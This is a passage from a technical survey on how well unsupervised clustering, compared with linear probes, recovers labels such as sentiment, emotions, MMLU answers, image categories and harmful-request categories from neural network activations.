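Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, created almost the same situation in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. They gave it movie reviews in two versions, one ending with the claim that the review was positive and the other that it was negative. They then ran k-means with two clusters on the activations from both versions. With an ordinary prompt, the clusters matched the true sentiment well. When they added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half, the clusters matched the added word instead, and their accuracy on sentiment dropped to chance (50%). A classifier trained on the sentiment labels worked well in all the experiments.

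Real datasets are unlikely to contain such a pattern, so they also tried adding a sentence in which a character, Alice, gives her opinion of the review. The clusters matched Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. In a plot of the first three principal components, the activations formed two large groups according to Alice's opinion, with subgroups for the review's sentiment, similar to the four groups in the two-neuron example.

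Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the random-word experiment with a smaller model, Mistral-7B, in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. A supervised classifier reached an accuracy of 0.94 on sentiment, while splitting the reviews along the first principal component gave 0.51. If the two groups are equal in size, these accuracies correspond to ARIs of about 0.77 and 0.

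The researchers then removed the effect of the random word. They averaged the activations from the two versions of each review, which cancels the difference between "positive" and "negative" but keeps the effect of the random word. They clustered these averages and rescaled the activations in each cluster separately. Splitting along the first principal component now gave an accuracy of 0.81. They rescaled activations only for the reviews they used to find the direction and tested it on other reviews without rescaling, so the sentiment information must have been in the original activations.

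*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reports that in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models, the performance of unsupervised probes, which learn without labels, changed abruptly from one layer to another, while that of supervised probes did not. The paper offers a similar explanation, that an unsupervised probe works only if the desired feature is the most prominent difference in the data, whereas a supervised probe only needs the feature to be there.

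### Emotions in seven language models

The researchers in those experiments planted the distraction themselves, whereas Iyer and colleagues studied ordinary text. Their results are among the few that include clusters, probes and a graded statistic for the same activations. They used GoEmotions, a set of English Reddit comments that annotators had labelled with 27 emotions or "neutral", and kept the 36,308 comments with exactly one label. They tested seven models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 and 9 billion parameters.

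They put each comment into a prompt that asked the model to name the comment's emotion in one word, and saved the activations at the last position of the prompt, just before the model would answer. They then scaled every vector to length 1, ran k-means with k = 28 at each layer, and compared the clusters with the labels. The peak AMIs of 0.171 to 0.213 all came from layers 76% to 94% of the way through the network.

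The probe scores of 0.360 to 0.404 came from the same layers, and are macro F1 scores on held-out comments. Let precision P be the share of comments given a label that really have it, and recall R the share of comments with that label that the probe finds. For K labels,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},\qquad \text{macro }F_1=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}F_{1,k}$$

Macro F1 gives every label the same weight, so "grief", which applies to 39 comments, counts as much as "neutral", which applies to 12,823. A probe that always answered "neutral" would be right 35% of the time but have a macro F1 of about 0.02. The probes also had a higher macro F1 than the models' own answers, which reached at most 0.289 when the prompt listed all 28 labels. That comparison is not entirely fair, because the probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled comments.

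To see what the clusters did follow, Iyer and colleagues varied k from 2 to 35 and computed the silhouette, which measures how well separated the clusters are without using any labels. For item i, let aᵢ be its average distance to the other items in its cluster and bᵢ its average distance to the items in the nearest other cluster. Then

$$s_i=\frac{b_i-a_i}{\max(a_i,b_i)}$$

and the silhouette is the average of sᵢ over all items. It is close to 1 for tight, distant clusters and close to 0 for clusters that run into each other. For the four temperature words, grouped into cold and hot, *freezing* and *boiling* each score 0.5 and the two words in the middle score 0, so the silhouette is 0.25.

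In all seven models, the silhouette score was highest at k = 2, and the two clusters were related to valence (whether an emotion is positive or negative). For comments labeled positive or negative, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for the two labels) was between 0.783 and 0.837, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Neutral and ambiguous comments did not clearly belong to either cluster.

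Valence plays a similar role here to topic in the two-neuron example, but it is related to the labels. Knowing that a comment is negative rules out joy and love but does not distinguish grief from fear. Clusters that follow valence therefore agree somewhat with the 28 labels, so their AMI is above zero.

K-means was also more likely to put comments with different labels in the same cluster when the labels came from the same emotion family. GoEmotions groups its emotions into six families, such as anger, fear and joy, with "neutral" as a seventh group. With k = 28, two comments with different labels from the same family shared a cluster with a probability of 0.050 to 0.060, compared with 0.027 to 0.031 for labels from different families. Within each model, the first probability was 1.7 to 2.2 times the second. Iyer and colleagues tested this by randomly reassigning labels to families 10,000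 times and got p = 0.0001 for every model, the lowest value possible with that many shuffles. Fear and nervousness ranked among the top three of 378 label pairs in every model.

They found the same pattern with a graded statistic. They averaged the activations of each label's comments and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in similar directions. In all seven models, labels from the same family had more similar averages than labels from different families (p ≤ 0.001 in six models and p = 0.0115 in the seventh). The families therefore show up in the clusters, in the similarities between averages and in the probes, which reached a macro F1 of 0.514 to 0.556 when predicting only the seven groups.

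Iyer and colleagues also measured how many clusters k-means needed to get within 5% of the highest AMI for each set of labels. It needed 13 to 17 for the 28 emotions, 3 to 6 for the seven groups and 2 to 4 for four classes of sentiment. A set of four labels usually takes fewer clusters to match than a set of 28, so this result would be unsurprising in many kinds of data, although they see it as further evidence that the models organize emotions coarsely.

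An AMI of about 0.2 is weak agreement rather than a null result. With 36,308 comments, shuffling the labels would typically give an AMI within 0.001 of zero. The clusters preserve some, but not all, of the information about the 28 emotions in the activations.

### How far the emotion result can be trusted

The labels are very unbalanced. More than a third of the comments are neutral, while grief, pride, nervousness and relief have fewer than 90 comments each. K-means minimizes a sum of squared distances over all comments, and splitting the neutral ones into several clusters can reduce that sum more than giving grief its own cluster. Iyer and colleagues did not repeat the full analysis with balanced classes or without the neutral comments, so some of the gap between the clustering and probe results could be due to imbalance.

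They also picked the layer with the highest AMI for each model and reported the probe's result at that layer. This choice favours the clusters, and the probes might have done better at another layer, so it is unlikely to have created the gap. However, the comments used to test the probes also helped determine the layer. The F1 scores are therefore good evidence that the emotions are decodable, but not an unbiased estimate of how well the best probe would do on new comments.

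The result for emotion families is weaker under another clustering method. Agglomerative clustering starts with every item in its own group and keeps merging the two closest groups. When Iyer and colleagues used it on a subsample with at most 100 comments per label, comments from the same family shared clusters more often than other comments did in 35% to 93% of configurations, depending on the model, and the difference was significant in 10% to 80%. They also switched from Euclidean to cosine distance, so it is unclear which change was responsible.

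Finally, the labels measure human emotion only indirectly. Annotators agreed relatively poorly on nervousness, one of the labels that the models' clusters mix with fear. The probes had to choose among all 28 labels at once, so they did not test whether a straight line can separate nervousness from fear. A probe trained on only those two labels would test this.

### Prompts and pooling

The choice of activations made a bigger difference to the AMI than the choice of model. Before the main study, Iyer and colleagues compared several procedures on the smallest Llama model. They varied the prompt and the pooling, which is the method for turning the vectors at many positions into a single one. The table shows the AMI at the best layer:

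| | 28 emotions | 4 classes of sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Comment alone | 0.106 | 0.056 |
| Prompt, final position | 0.171 | 0.129 |
| Prompt, average over the comment | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Prompt, average over the whole prompt | 0.042 | 0.003 |

With the same model and the same comments, the AMI for sentiment can be either 0.129 or 0.003. A researcher who had averaged over the prompt might well have concluded that the model does not represent sentiment. (Even 0.003 need not be a null result by a permutation test. If this comparison used all 36,308 comments, shuffled labels would almost never score so high.)

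A likely reason for the drop is that the model prepares its answer at the final position, and averaging mixes that vector with many others that have less to do with emotion. Suppose a label shifts the activations at one of 25 positions by 2 standard deviations, and the noise is independent at each position. Averaging reduces the shift from 2 to 0.08 and the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.2. A difference in topic that affects every position keeps its full size, so k-means will cluster by topic. The probe's best possible accuracy also falls, from 84% to 58%.

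Averaging over the whole prompt may also add variation that has little to do with sentiment. In these models, the vector at each position depends only on the text up to that point, so the instructions before a comment produce the same vectors every time. These vectors make up a larger share of the average when the comment is short, and the average therefore varies with comment length.

Averaging over tokens can work better than using the last token, depending on the prompt. In *Resource-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models for Text Embeddings via Prompt Engineering*, Roth, Rappensperger and colleagues (2025) clustered 21 English datasets using activations from Llama-3.2-1B. Without a prompt, averaging scored 45.8% and the last token scored 33.2%. When they wrapped each text in a prompt about which cluster it belongs to, the last-token score rose to 46.8%, while averaging scored 45.3%.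 Phrasing the prompt as a question lowered the last-token score to 30.8%. Iyer and colleagues compared the pooling methods only with the emotion prompt, so their table may overstate how poorly averaging works in general.

Other comparisons also found no single best pooling method. For individual words, *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that averaging over the word's tokens gave the most consistent AMI. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out that averaging dilutes signals active in only a few tokens, while taking the maximum strengthens them. In its tests, the last token was best for detecting environmental content in sentences, and the maximum was best for social and governance content.

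Small changes in prompt wording can also affect how well clusters match the labels. Farquhar and colleagues tested Chinchilla on questions that invite common misconceptions and split its activations into two clusters. The clusters matched true and false answers better when they added an instruction to interpret the questions literally. In other models, the differences between prompts were less systematic.

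### Whether the labels were lost or buried

Iyer and colleagues did not report a probe for the averaged activations, so their results cannot show whether averaging removed the sentiment information or only made it too faint for k-means to detect. The example with 25 positions shows that both can happen.

Some indirect evidence suggests that probes tolerate averaging. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) trained linear probes on three language models to detect 17 concepts in text, such as an academic tone or toxicity. The mean AUROC was 0.770 after averaging over all tokens and 0.764 for the last token, so the choice barely mattered overall. However, most of the passages were 300 to 500 tokens long, and Agarwal did not study prompts that ask the model for an answer. Averaging could do more damage with the emotion prompt, which concentrates information at the final position.

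Text genres provide another example. Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, averaged Mistral-7B's activations over each text and trained simple classifiers to predict the text's genre. The best macro F1 was 0.98 for five genres of machine-written text and 0.71 for eight categories of web pages, such as news reports and personal blogs. As a control, they trained the same classifiers on activations from a copy of Mistral-7B with random parameters, and the scores were lower on both datasets.

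They also drew two-dimensional maps of the texts. On the map of the web pages, the categories overlapped so much that they were almost indistinguishable, although the probes could tell them apart fairly well. The maps are only weak evidence about how Mistral-7B's activations would cluster, because they used vectors from a different model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and the researchers did not compute a clustering score. Reducing hundreds of dimensions to two can also make separate groups overlap. The study is still good evidence that probes can decode genre from averaged activations.

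Comparing k-means and a linear probe directly requires running both on the same vectors and expressing the results in the same unit. An AMI of 0.2 cannot be subtracted from a macro F1 of 0.4. *InfoTaxa* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for image models by measuring both results in bits. It estimates how much a probe reduces uncertainty about a held-out item's label, then does the same for a predictor given only the item's cluster. It divides the second number by the first and calls the ratio clustering efficiency.

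One test used 47,260 photographs of insects, an image model called BioCLIP 2 and a clustering method other than k-means. The clusters retained 91% of the information that a probe could read about an insect's order, the broadest category, and 53% of what it could read about species. Knowing the cluster left as much uncertainty as a choice among about 105 equally likely species. The probe reduced this to 4.5, and adding the insect's DNA reduced it to 1.1. Species clustered poorly both because the clusters lost information that the image model's vectors contained and because the vectors lacked information that the DNA could supply.

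The ratio depends on the probe, and it can exceed 1 because the probe and the clusters are different kinds of predictor. BioCLIP 2's training data also included these specimens, although DINOv3, an image model trained without explicit labels from this collection, showed a similar pattern. The same calculation for the averaged emotion activations would need only one more probe. If that probe did no better than the clusters, averaging would have removed the sentiment information that a linear probe can read. If it did much better, the AMI of 0.003 would mean that k-means had missed sentiment information still present in the averaged activations.

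## When clusters must be separated by gaps

Density-peak clustering, unlike k-means, separates two clusters only if there is a sparser region between them. The data therefore determine the number of clusters, which can be one. This makes the method a better test of whether activations form discrete groups, but it can also give an ARI of zero for labels that a linear probe predicts accurately.

### From distances to clusters

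*Automatic topography of high-dimensional data sets by non-parametric Density Peak clustering* (d'Errico, Facco and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that researchers have since applied to neural networks. This version uses only the distances between points.

The algorithm first estimates the intrinsic dimension d, the number of coordinates needed to describe where the points lie. A crumpled sheet of paper sits in three dimensions but has an intrinsic dimension of two. If the density is even, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows in proportion to r^d. The 2k-th nearest neighbour is therefore about 2^(1/d) times as far away as the k-th, which is 1.41 times as far when d is 2 and 1.04 times when d is 16. The algorithm measures these ratios across the data and estimates d from them.

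Next comes the density around each point i:

$$\rho_i=\frac{k}{N\,\omega_d\,r_{i,k}^{\,d}}$$

N is the number of points, r_{i,k} is the distance from point i to its k-th nearest neighbour, and ω_d is the volume of a d-dimensional ball of radius 1. Here d is the intrinsic dimension, not the number of neurons, which can be hundreds of times larger.

A point is a peak if it is denser than all its k nearest neighbours and is not among the k nearest neighbours of any denser point. Every other point joins the cluster of its nearest denser neighbour. Where two clusters meet, the densest point on the border is the saddle point, like the pass between two mountains.

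Many of these peaks are accidents of sampling, so the last step is a significance test. The algorithm merges a peak with its neighbour if

$$\log\rho_{\text{peak}}-\log\rho_{\text{saddle}}<Z\,(\varepsilon_{\text{peak}}+\varepsilon_{\text{saddle}}),\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{4k+2}{k(k-1)}}$$

where ε is the estimated error of a log density and Z sets the level of confidence. With 30 neighbours at both points and Z = 1.6, the default in the software package *DADApy* (2022), the right-hand side is 1.2. A peak then survives only if it is at least 3.3 times as dense as the saddle point.

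Raising Z removes more accidental peaks but also merges more real ones. When d'Errico and colleagues clustered 9,684 protein sequences, the test merged two known protein families because the density estimates there were too uncertain to distinguish the faint dip between the families from noise.

### Two classes under one peak

Suppose two equally common classes each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and their means are a distance Δ apart. The curvature of the combined density at the midpoint between them is

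$$f''(0)=\Big(\frac{\Delta^2}{4}-1\Big)\,\varphi\!\Big(\frac{\Delta}{2}\Big)$$

where φ is the standard normal density. Below Δ = 2 the curvature is negative, so the midpoint is the top of a single hump. Améndola, Engström and Haase (2017), in *Maximum Number of Modes of Gaussian Mixtures*, trace this threshold to work from the 1950s and 1960s: the density has one peak if and only if the means are at most 2 standard deviations apart. At exactly that distance, a linear readout that cuts at the midpoint already classifies 84% of items correctly.

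In the earlier two-neuron example, the two label groups have means of −1 and +1, which puts them exactly at the threshold. Even without the topic, density-peak clustering would in the ideal case return one cluster, giving an ARI of 0, while k-means would give 0.47.

Adding neurons does not change the threshold if both classes have the same shape. Ray and Lindsay (2005) prove in *The topography of multivariate normal mixtures* that every peak and saddle point then lies on the line between the two means. But small differences can add up across neurons. If the class means differ by 0.4 standard deviations on each of 100 independent neurons, they are 4 standard deviations apart overall.

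The significance test requires a deep enough dip in density between the two peaks. For well-separated classes, the peak is about ½·exp(Δ²/8) times as dense as the saddle point. This ratio reaches the required 3.3 only at Δ = 3.9, where a linear readout is right 97% of the time. When the readout's accuracy is between 84% and 97%, the density has two peaks, but the algorithm would usually merge them at these settings.

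Separate peaks are even less likely when one class is rare. According to a formula that Améndola and colleagues quote, if one class makes up 10% of the items, the density must have a single peak when the class means are up to 2.9 standard deviations apart. At 2.9 standard deviations, a cut at the midpoint would classify 93% of each class correctly.

A linear readout can even be perfect without any gap, as in the single cluster that Kriegeskorte and Kievit divide with a straight line.

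Each peak also need not correspond to a class. Ray and Lindsay show that two elongated normal distributions at right angles can produce three peaks, the third where they cross. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examines 750 metaphors about time written by 15 language models. An earlier paper had reported two clusters of ideas in such responses. When a language model labelled the image in each metaphor, one image dominated and many others each appeared rarely. The 2026 paper argues that a claim about ideas needs this kind of count, since peaks in an embedding space need not match ideas.

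### How much separation clustering needs

Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, measured how often common algorithms detect real groups. They drew artificial datasets from two to four normal distributions and counted a detection when the silhouette reached 0.5. The last two columns below give their results for 160 items split into two equal groups. HDBSCAN is another method that looks for dense regions.

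| Distance between means (Δ) | Best linear accuracy | Peak density ÷ saddle density | Detected by k-means | Detected by HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | one peak | 0% | 38% |
| 2 | 84% | one peak | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 93% | 1.6 | 22% | 87% |
| 4 | 98% | 3.7 | 100% | 96% |
| 5 | 99% | 11 | 100% | 100% |

Dalmaijer and colleagues recommend having 20 to 30 items per expected group, and clustering only when a large separation is likely. For k-means and HDBSCAN, a large separation is about 4 standard deviations. If one group contains only 10% of the items, k-means needs about 5 and HDBSCAN about 6.

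More data does not make up for a small separation. At Δ = 3, the detection rate of k-means falls from 58% with 10 items to 22% with 160. The average silhouette at this distance is probably just under 0.5, a value that small samples exceed more often by chance. Fuzzy k-means, which gives each item a degree of membership in every cluster, does better at Δ = 3, with detection rates of 82% for 20 items and 98% for 160. But it is a less strict test because it uses its own silhouette, which gives higher scores.

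Some of HDBSCAN's detections at Δ = 1 and Δ = 2 may be false alarms, since the density has only one peak there. Dalmaijer and colleagues tested k-means, its fuzzy version and mixture models on data with a single group and found no false alarms, but they did not report this test for HDBSCAN.

These requirements apply when a researcher has no labels and wants to know whether groups exist. Agreement with known labels can exceed chance at much smaller distances. For example, k-means reaches an ARI of 0.47 at Δ = 2. Failure to detect clusters, even in a large dataset, is therefore weak evidence that the labels cannot be decoded.

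### Answers and subjects in Llama and Mistral

Answers without clear peaks occur in real language models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test with 57 subjects and four options per question, labelled A to D. In *The Representation Landscape of Few-Shot Learning and Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Doimo, Serra and colleagues (2024) ran 9,181 MMLU questions through Llama and Mistral models. They saved the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, and applied density-peak clustering with k = 16 and Z = 1.6.

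They compared models that saw five solved examples before each question with models that saw no examples but had received further training (fine-tuning) on up to 1,439 MMLU questions. The two methods gave similar accuracy but very different clusters in the later layers:

| | Accuracy, five examples | ARI with answers | Accuracy, fine-tuned | ARI with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 65.1% | below 0.05 | 64.8% | about 0.25 |
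| Mistral-7B | 62.1% | below 0.05 | 59.9% | about 0.20 |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.5% | 0.35–0.40 | 79.0% | about 0.45 |

With five examples, a single cluster held 70% of the questions in Llama-3-8B's last layers. After fine-tuning, four or five large clusters held more than 70%, and most of the questions in each had the same letter.

The low ARI does not show that the answer was missing. A language model ends with a linear readout, which multiplies the final activations by one set of weights per token and gives the highest probability to the tokens with the highest scores. Llama-3-8B gets about 65% of the answers right, so a linear readout of its final activations must be able to do the same. Doimo and colleagues explain the missing peaks in terms of confidence. An activation gives the right answer if it falls on the correct side of a boundary, and no gap forms if many activations lie close to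 that boundary. Doimo and colleagues did not train probes on the earlier layers, so their results do not show where the answer first becomes decodable.

The fine-tuned scores also look worse than they are. Suppose the clusters matched the model's own answers perfectly, but the labels were the correct answers. If a share p of the answers is correct, the four letters are equally common and errors fall evenly on the wrong letters, then

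$$\mathrm{ARI}\approx\Big(\frac{4p-1}{3}\Big)^2$$

This gives 0.28 for the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, 0.22 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Llama-3-70B, all slightly above the reported values. Doimo and colleagues say the labels are the MMLU answers for these models but the model's predicted letters for Llama 2. The close match suggests they used the correct answers here. If so, an ARI of 0.25 is nearly as high as a model with 65% accuracy can reach. The same limit applies to Llama-3-8B with five examples, so its score below 0.05 still reflects much weaker clustering.

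Examples in the prompt had the opposite effect on clustering by subject. In Llama-3-8B, the ARI between the clusters and the 57 subjects rose from below 0.27 without examples to 0.82 with five, and it peaked in the third or fourth layer. At the peak, more than 80% of the questions in 75 of the 77 clusters came from one subject. The saddle points between clusters were denser when the clusters came from related fields, such as medicine and biology. The highest ARI was 0.72 in Llama-3-70B and 0.63 in Mistral-7B.

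Without examples, the clusters still mixed many subjects at Z = 0, where every local peak counts as significant, so the significance test alone does not explain the lower score. MMLU supplies five examples for each subject, so a prompt with examples contains far more text about the subject than a question alone, which may explain much of the higher score with examples. A probe could show whether the subject was already decodable without them.

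These models are now old, and later studies address somewhat different questions. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, tracked intrinsic dimension in 28 open models as they answered multiple-choice questions. In most models, the dimension peaked near the layer where the model began to favour one answer confidently, but the study did not count density peaks. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) reports that 14 high-school subjects from MMLU form visible clusters at layers 2, 8 and 19 of a language model. The evidence is a two-dimensional map, which can exaggerate gaps, and there is no ARI to compare with the earlier scores.

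### When peaks show what probes miss

Density peaks can reveal a change in image networks that probe accuracy does not show. In *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020) followed 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet categories through ResNet152, an image classifier with more than 150 layers.

At the input, the images formed two large peaks, roughly one for light images and one for dark ones. By layer 34 only one peak remained. Two large peaks appeared again at layer 97, this time for animals and artefacts, and by layer 142 they held 97% of the images. At that layer, the ARI was 0.22 with the animal/artefact labels and still about 0 with the 300 categories. The ARI with the 300 categories rose to 0.55 in the remaining layers.

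The categories separated hierarchically. At layer 145, groups of similar categories, such as several breeds of dog or several kinds of car, formed peaks. More of these groups had split by layer 148, and from layer 152 there was about one peak per category. In the last layer, the saddle points between animal peaks reproduced much of the biological family tree.

As the categories separated, the ARI with the animal/artefact labels dropped back to 0. This happened because, as with the nested emotion labels, the numbers of groups didn't match. Even 300 perfect clusters have an ARI of only 0.007 with two equally common labels. The network still distinguished animals from artefacts, since peaks for animals lay mostly on one side of the arrangement and peaks for artefacts on the other.

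*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* compares these scores with the accuracy of linear probes, trained on five-sixths of the same images and tested on the rest. In ResNet152, probe accuracy rose almost linearly through the layers. It levelled off around layer 124 for animals and objects, and only at the end of the network for the 300 categories. The steady rise gives no sign that the categories split apart within about ten layers. Once accuracy has levelled off, a probe cannot distinguish a layer with two broad groups from one with hundreds of narrow ones.

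The sudden split does not occur in every model. In a 24-block Vision Transformer, the ARI between the clusters and the 300 categories began to rise around block 13, before probe accuracy levelled off around block 18.

The same thesis gives a clear example of a misleading null result. Image GPT learned to generate images without category labels, and the ARI between its clusters and the 300 categories was essentially zero in every layer. Yet at layer 20, an average of 35% of an image's 30 nearest neighbours belonged to the same category, compared with about 0.3% by chance. Images in the same category strongly tended to lie close together, but the categories did not form separate peaks in density.

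In another image classifier, VGG19, the ARI between the clusters and the animal and object labels fell after a pooling layer, which summarises small patches of the image. The layer had moved two large peaks closer together without mixing their contents, and the significance test merged them. The ARI can therefore fall because a gap has narrowed, even when the network has not mixed the classes.

### Density in many dimensions

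All these results depend on density estimates, which become less reliable as the dimension grows. The number of points needed rises exponentially with the dimension, but *Density Level Set Estimation on Manifolds with DBSCAN* (2017) proves that only the intrinsic dimension matters for a related clustering method. Density methods would otherwise be unusable on networks. In language models with more than 3,500 dimensions per layer, *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) finds intrinsic dimensions orders of magnitude lower, with a peak in the middle layers.

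Local density is hard to estimate even in 16 dimensions. If 9,181 points filled a d-dimensional ball evenly, a smaller ball around its centre would need a radius of (16/9181)^(1/d) times the full radius to contain 16 of them. That is 4% of the full radius in two dimensions but 67% in sixteen. The density estimate then averages over a region that spans much of the dataset, which can smooth away a narrow gap.

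Better density estimators help somewhat. Carli, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Density Estimation via Binless Multidimensional Integration*, note that standard fixed-width kernel estimates become biased beyond two or three dimensions. Their method adapts to the data and outperformed the alternatives on artificial datasets with up to 20 dimensions.

Doimo, Serra and colleagues consider density estimates reliable up to an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 20. For the MMLU activations, they found intrinsic dimensions between 4 and 22, mostly below 16. Most of their layers are within the limit, but the middle of the fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, at 21, exceeds it.

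The ImageNet results are less reliable in the middle of the network. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* gives typical intrinsic dimensions of 10 to 100 for ResNet152, with the maximum around layer 34, which is also where the two input peaks had merged into one. The single peak may be real, but an estimator that could no longer resolve the gaps would also tend to produce one.

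The number of neighbours, k, also affects how many peaks the algorithm finds. With k fixed at 30, it found four peaks in ResNet152's input, and with k adapted to each point it found 49, although most of the extra peaks contained only a few images. Before treating a single peak as evidence that there are no groups, researchers can plant groups with a known separation in data of the same size and intrinsic dimension, and check that the algorithm finds them.

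## Near-zero agreement among a few dozen concept directions

The clusterings discussed so far group inputs, usually thousands of them. Researchers also cluster concept vectors, which are directions in activation space that each represent one concept. Such a vector may be the weights of a linear probe, or the difference between a model's average activations on texts with and without the concept. Each concept supplies only one vector, so an ARI can be computed from as few as a few dozen points, each of which is an uncertain estimate.

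### Fifty-five harms in eleven categories

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to recognise 55 kinds of harmful request, such as ransomware and employment scams. The requests come from CatQA, a dataset from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) with 11 categories, each with five subcategories of ten questions.

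At each of the model's 32 layers, every probe learned to distinguish the ten questions of one subcategory from ten harmless prompts. Accuracy on held-out data averaged about 0.90. Shah and colleagues then ran k-means on each layer's 55 weight vectors and compared the clusters with the 11 categories. The ARI averaged 0.0003 and never exceeded 0.072.

How far from zero would chance take the score? Shah and colleagues do not give the number of clusters, but 11 clusters of five are a natural case to calculate. The 55 subcategories form 1,485 pairs, of which 110 share a category and 110 share a cluster. If T is the number of pairs that share both, shuffled categories give an average T of 8.1. For the variance, T² counts every ordered combination of two same-category pairs: 110 combine a pair with itself, 660 overlap in one subcategory and 11,330 do not overlap. So

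$$\mathrm{Var}(T)=110\,p_2+660\,p_3+11{,}330\,p_{2,2}-(110\,p_2)^2\approx7.3$$

where p₂ = 0.0741 is the probability that two given subcategories share a cluster, p₃ = 0.0042 that three do, and p₂,₂ = 0.0055 that two separate pairs each do. The standard deviation of T is 2.7, and dividing by 110 − 8.1 gives 0.026 for the ARI.

The 32 reported scores have a standard deviation of 0.034, a little more than the calculated value, with 14 above zero and 18 below. The highest score, 0.072, comes from layer 18. It is 2.7 calculated standard deviations above zero, but the highest of 32 random scores is usually about two standard deviations above zero. Layers 17 and 19 scored −0.045 and −0.056, and a real grouping would probably not disappear from one layer to the next.

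This null result is quite tight. If the layers were independent, the average would have a standard error of 0.006, which would rule out a typical ARI much above 0.01, or about one extra pair out of 110. The layers share their prompts, so the true uncertainty may be larger. The k-means clusters of these weight vectors are almost unrelated to CatQA's categories, but this doesn't settle whether Llama represents related harms in related ways.

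CatQA's categories are also only one sensible way to group the concepts. CatQA puts "weapon" under illegal activity but "weapon making" under physical harm, and "scamming" under fraud but "investment scams" under economic harm. Clusters that kept the weapon concepts together, or the scam concepts together, would lower the adjusted Rand index.

### A direction that the probes share

Shah and colleagues also measured how many directions it takes to describe the 55 weight vectors. They used singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for the most squared weight, then the next, and so on. In every layer but the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the squared weight. If all the vectors had the same length and their parts outside that direction were unrelated, any two would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95.

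This is unsurprising given how the probes were trained. All 55 used the same ten safe prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, as their contrast. No probe had to distinguish ransomware from spyware, so they could all reach an accuracy of 0.90 by using one general signal. That signal may not be purely about harm, because the sample questions that Bhardwaj and colleagues print all begin with "How can I", and a probe could use that phrasing.

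It is tempting to conclude that the shared direction hid the categories from k-means, but this is only partly right. Write each weight vector as a length aᵢ along the shared direction u plus a remainder eᵢ at right angles to it. Then

$$w_i=a_i u+e_i,\qquad \lVert w_i-w_j\rVert^2=(a_i-a_j)^2+\lVert e_i-e_j\rVert^2$$

If all the aᵢ are equal, the shared part cancels. For the same reason, subtracting the average vector from all 55 (mean-centring) has no effect on k-means.

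If the aᵢ vary with a standard deviation of 20% of their average, the variance along u is 3.7% of the total squared weight, while the 5% that lies outside u is spread over as many as 54 directions. K-means would therefore partly sort the probes by the length of their weight vectors. Projecting out u would prevent this because it removes the aᵢ.

Cosine similarities suffer even when the lengths are equal, because a large shared part makes all the vectors nearly parallel. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, measured the effect with mathematical concepts such as monoid, group and metric space. A language model wrote up to 90 short texts about each concept, and Gangloff averaged another model's activations at the last token of each text. One set of vectors then subtracted the average for generic mathematics, and a second set subtracted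 the average over all concepts. For a 7-billion-parameter model at layer 16:

| | Generic mathematics subtracted | Average over concepts subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine between two concepts | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Relative score on the parent concept | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Relative score on an unrelated concept | 0.86 | −0.03 |
| AUROC, parent against unrelated | 0.78 | 0.90 |

A parent is a more general structure (every group is a monoid, for example, so monoids are a parent of groups). The relative score compares how strongly texts about one concept point along a second concept's vector with how strongly the second concept's own texts do. With the generic baseline, texts about groups would score nearly as high on an unrelated structure as on monoids, whereas centring separates the two scores.

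Centred vectors also showed graded structure. The relative score between a concept and a more general one fell from 0.42 when the two were three steps apart in the network of definitions to 0.26 when they were five steps apart. However, word statistics from the same texts showed the same decline, so the decline may reflect little more than vocabulary.

### How much ten prompts can tell

A concept vector built from a few prompts is very noisy. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed difference-of-means vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using random subsets drawn from 500 prompt pairs. For most behaviours, the vector from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from all 500, and using 150 pairs raised it above 0.95.

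These figures allow a rough estimate for ten prompts. Suppose each pair contributes independent noise, and let c be the squared length of one pair's noise relative to that of the true vector. The cosine between the vector from n pairs and the vector from all 500 is then approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+c/500}{1+c/n}}$$

A behaviour whose cosine just reaches 0.9 at n = 100 has c ≈ 31, and at n = 10 its cosine would be only about 0.5. The cosine between two vectors from separate sets of ten pairs would be even lower, at n/(n + c), or 0.24, which is the vector's reliability. Shah and colleagues trained probes on every token instead of averaging one activation per prompt, so their vectors may be more or less reliable than this.

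Low reliability caps whatever one measures afterwards. With a reliability of 0.24, two concepts with exactly the same true direction would have an average cosine of 0.24. Correlations have a similar ceiling:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}$$

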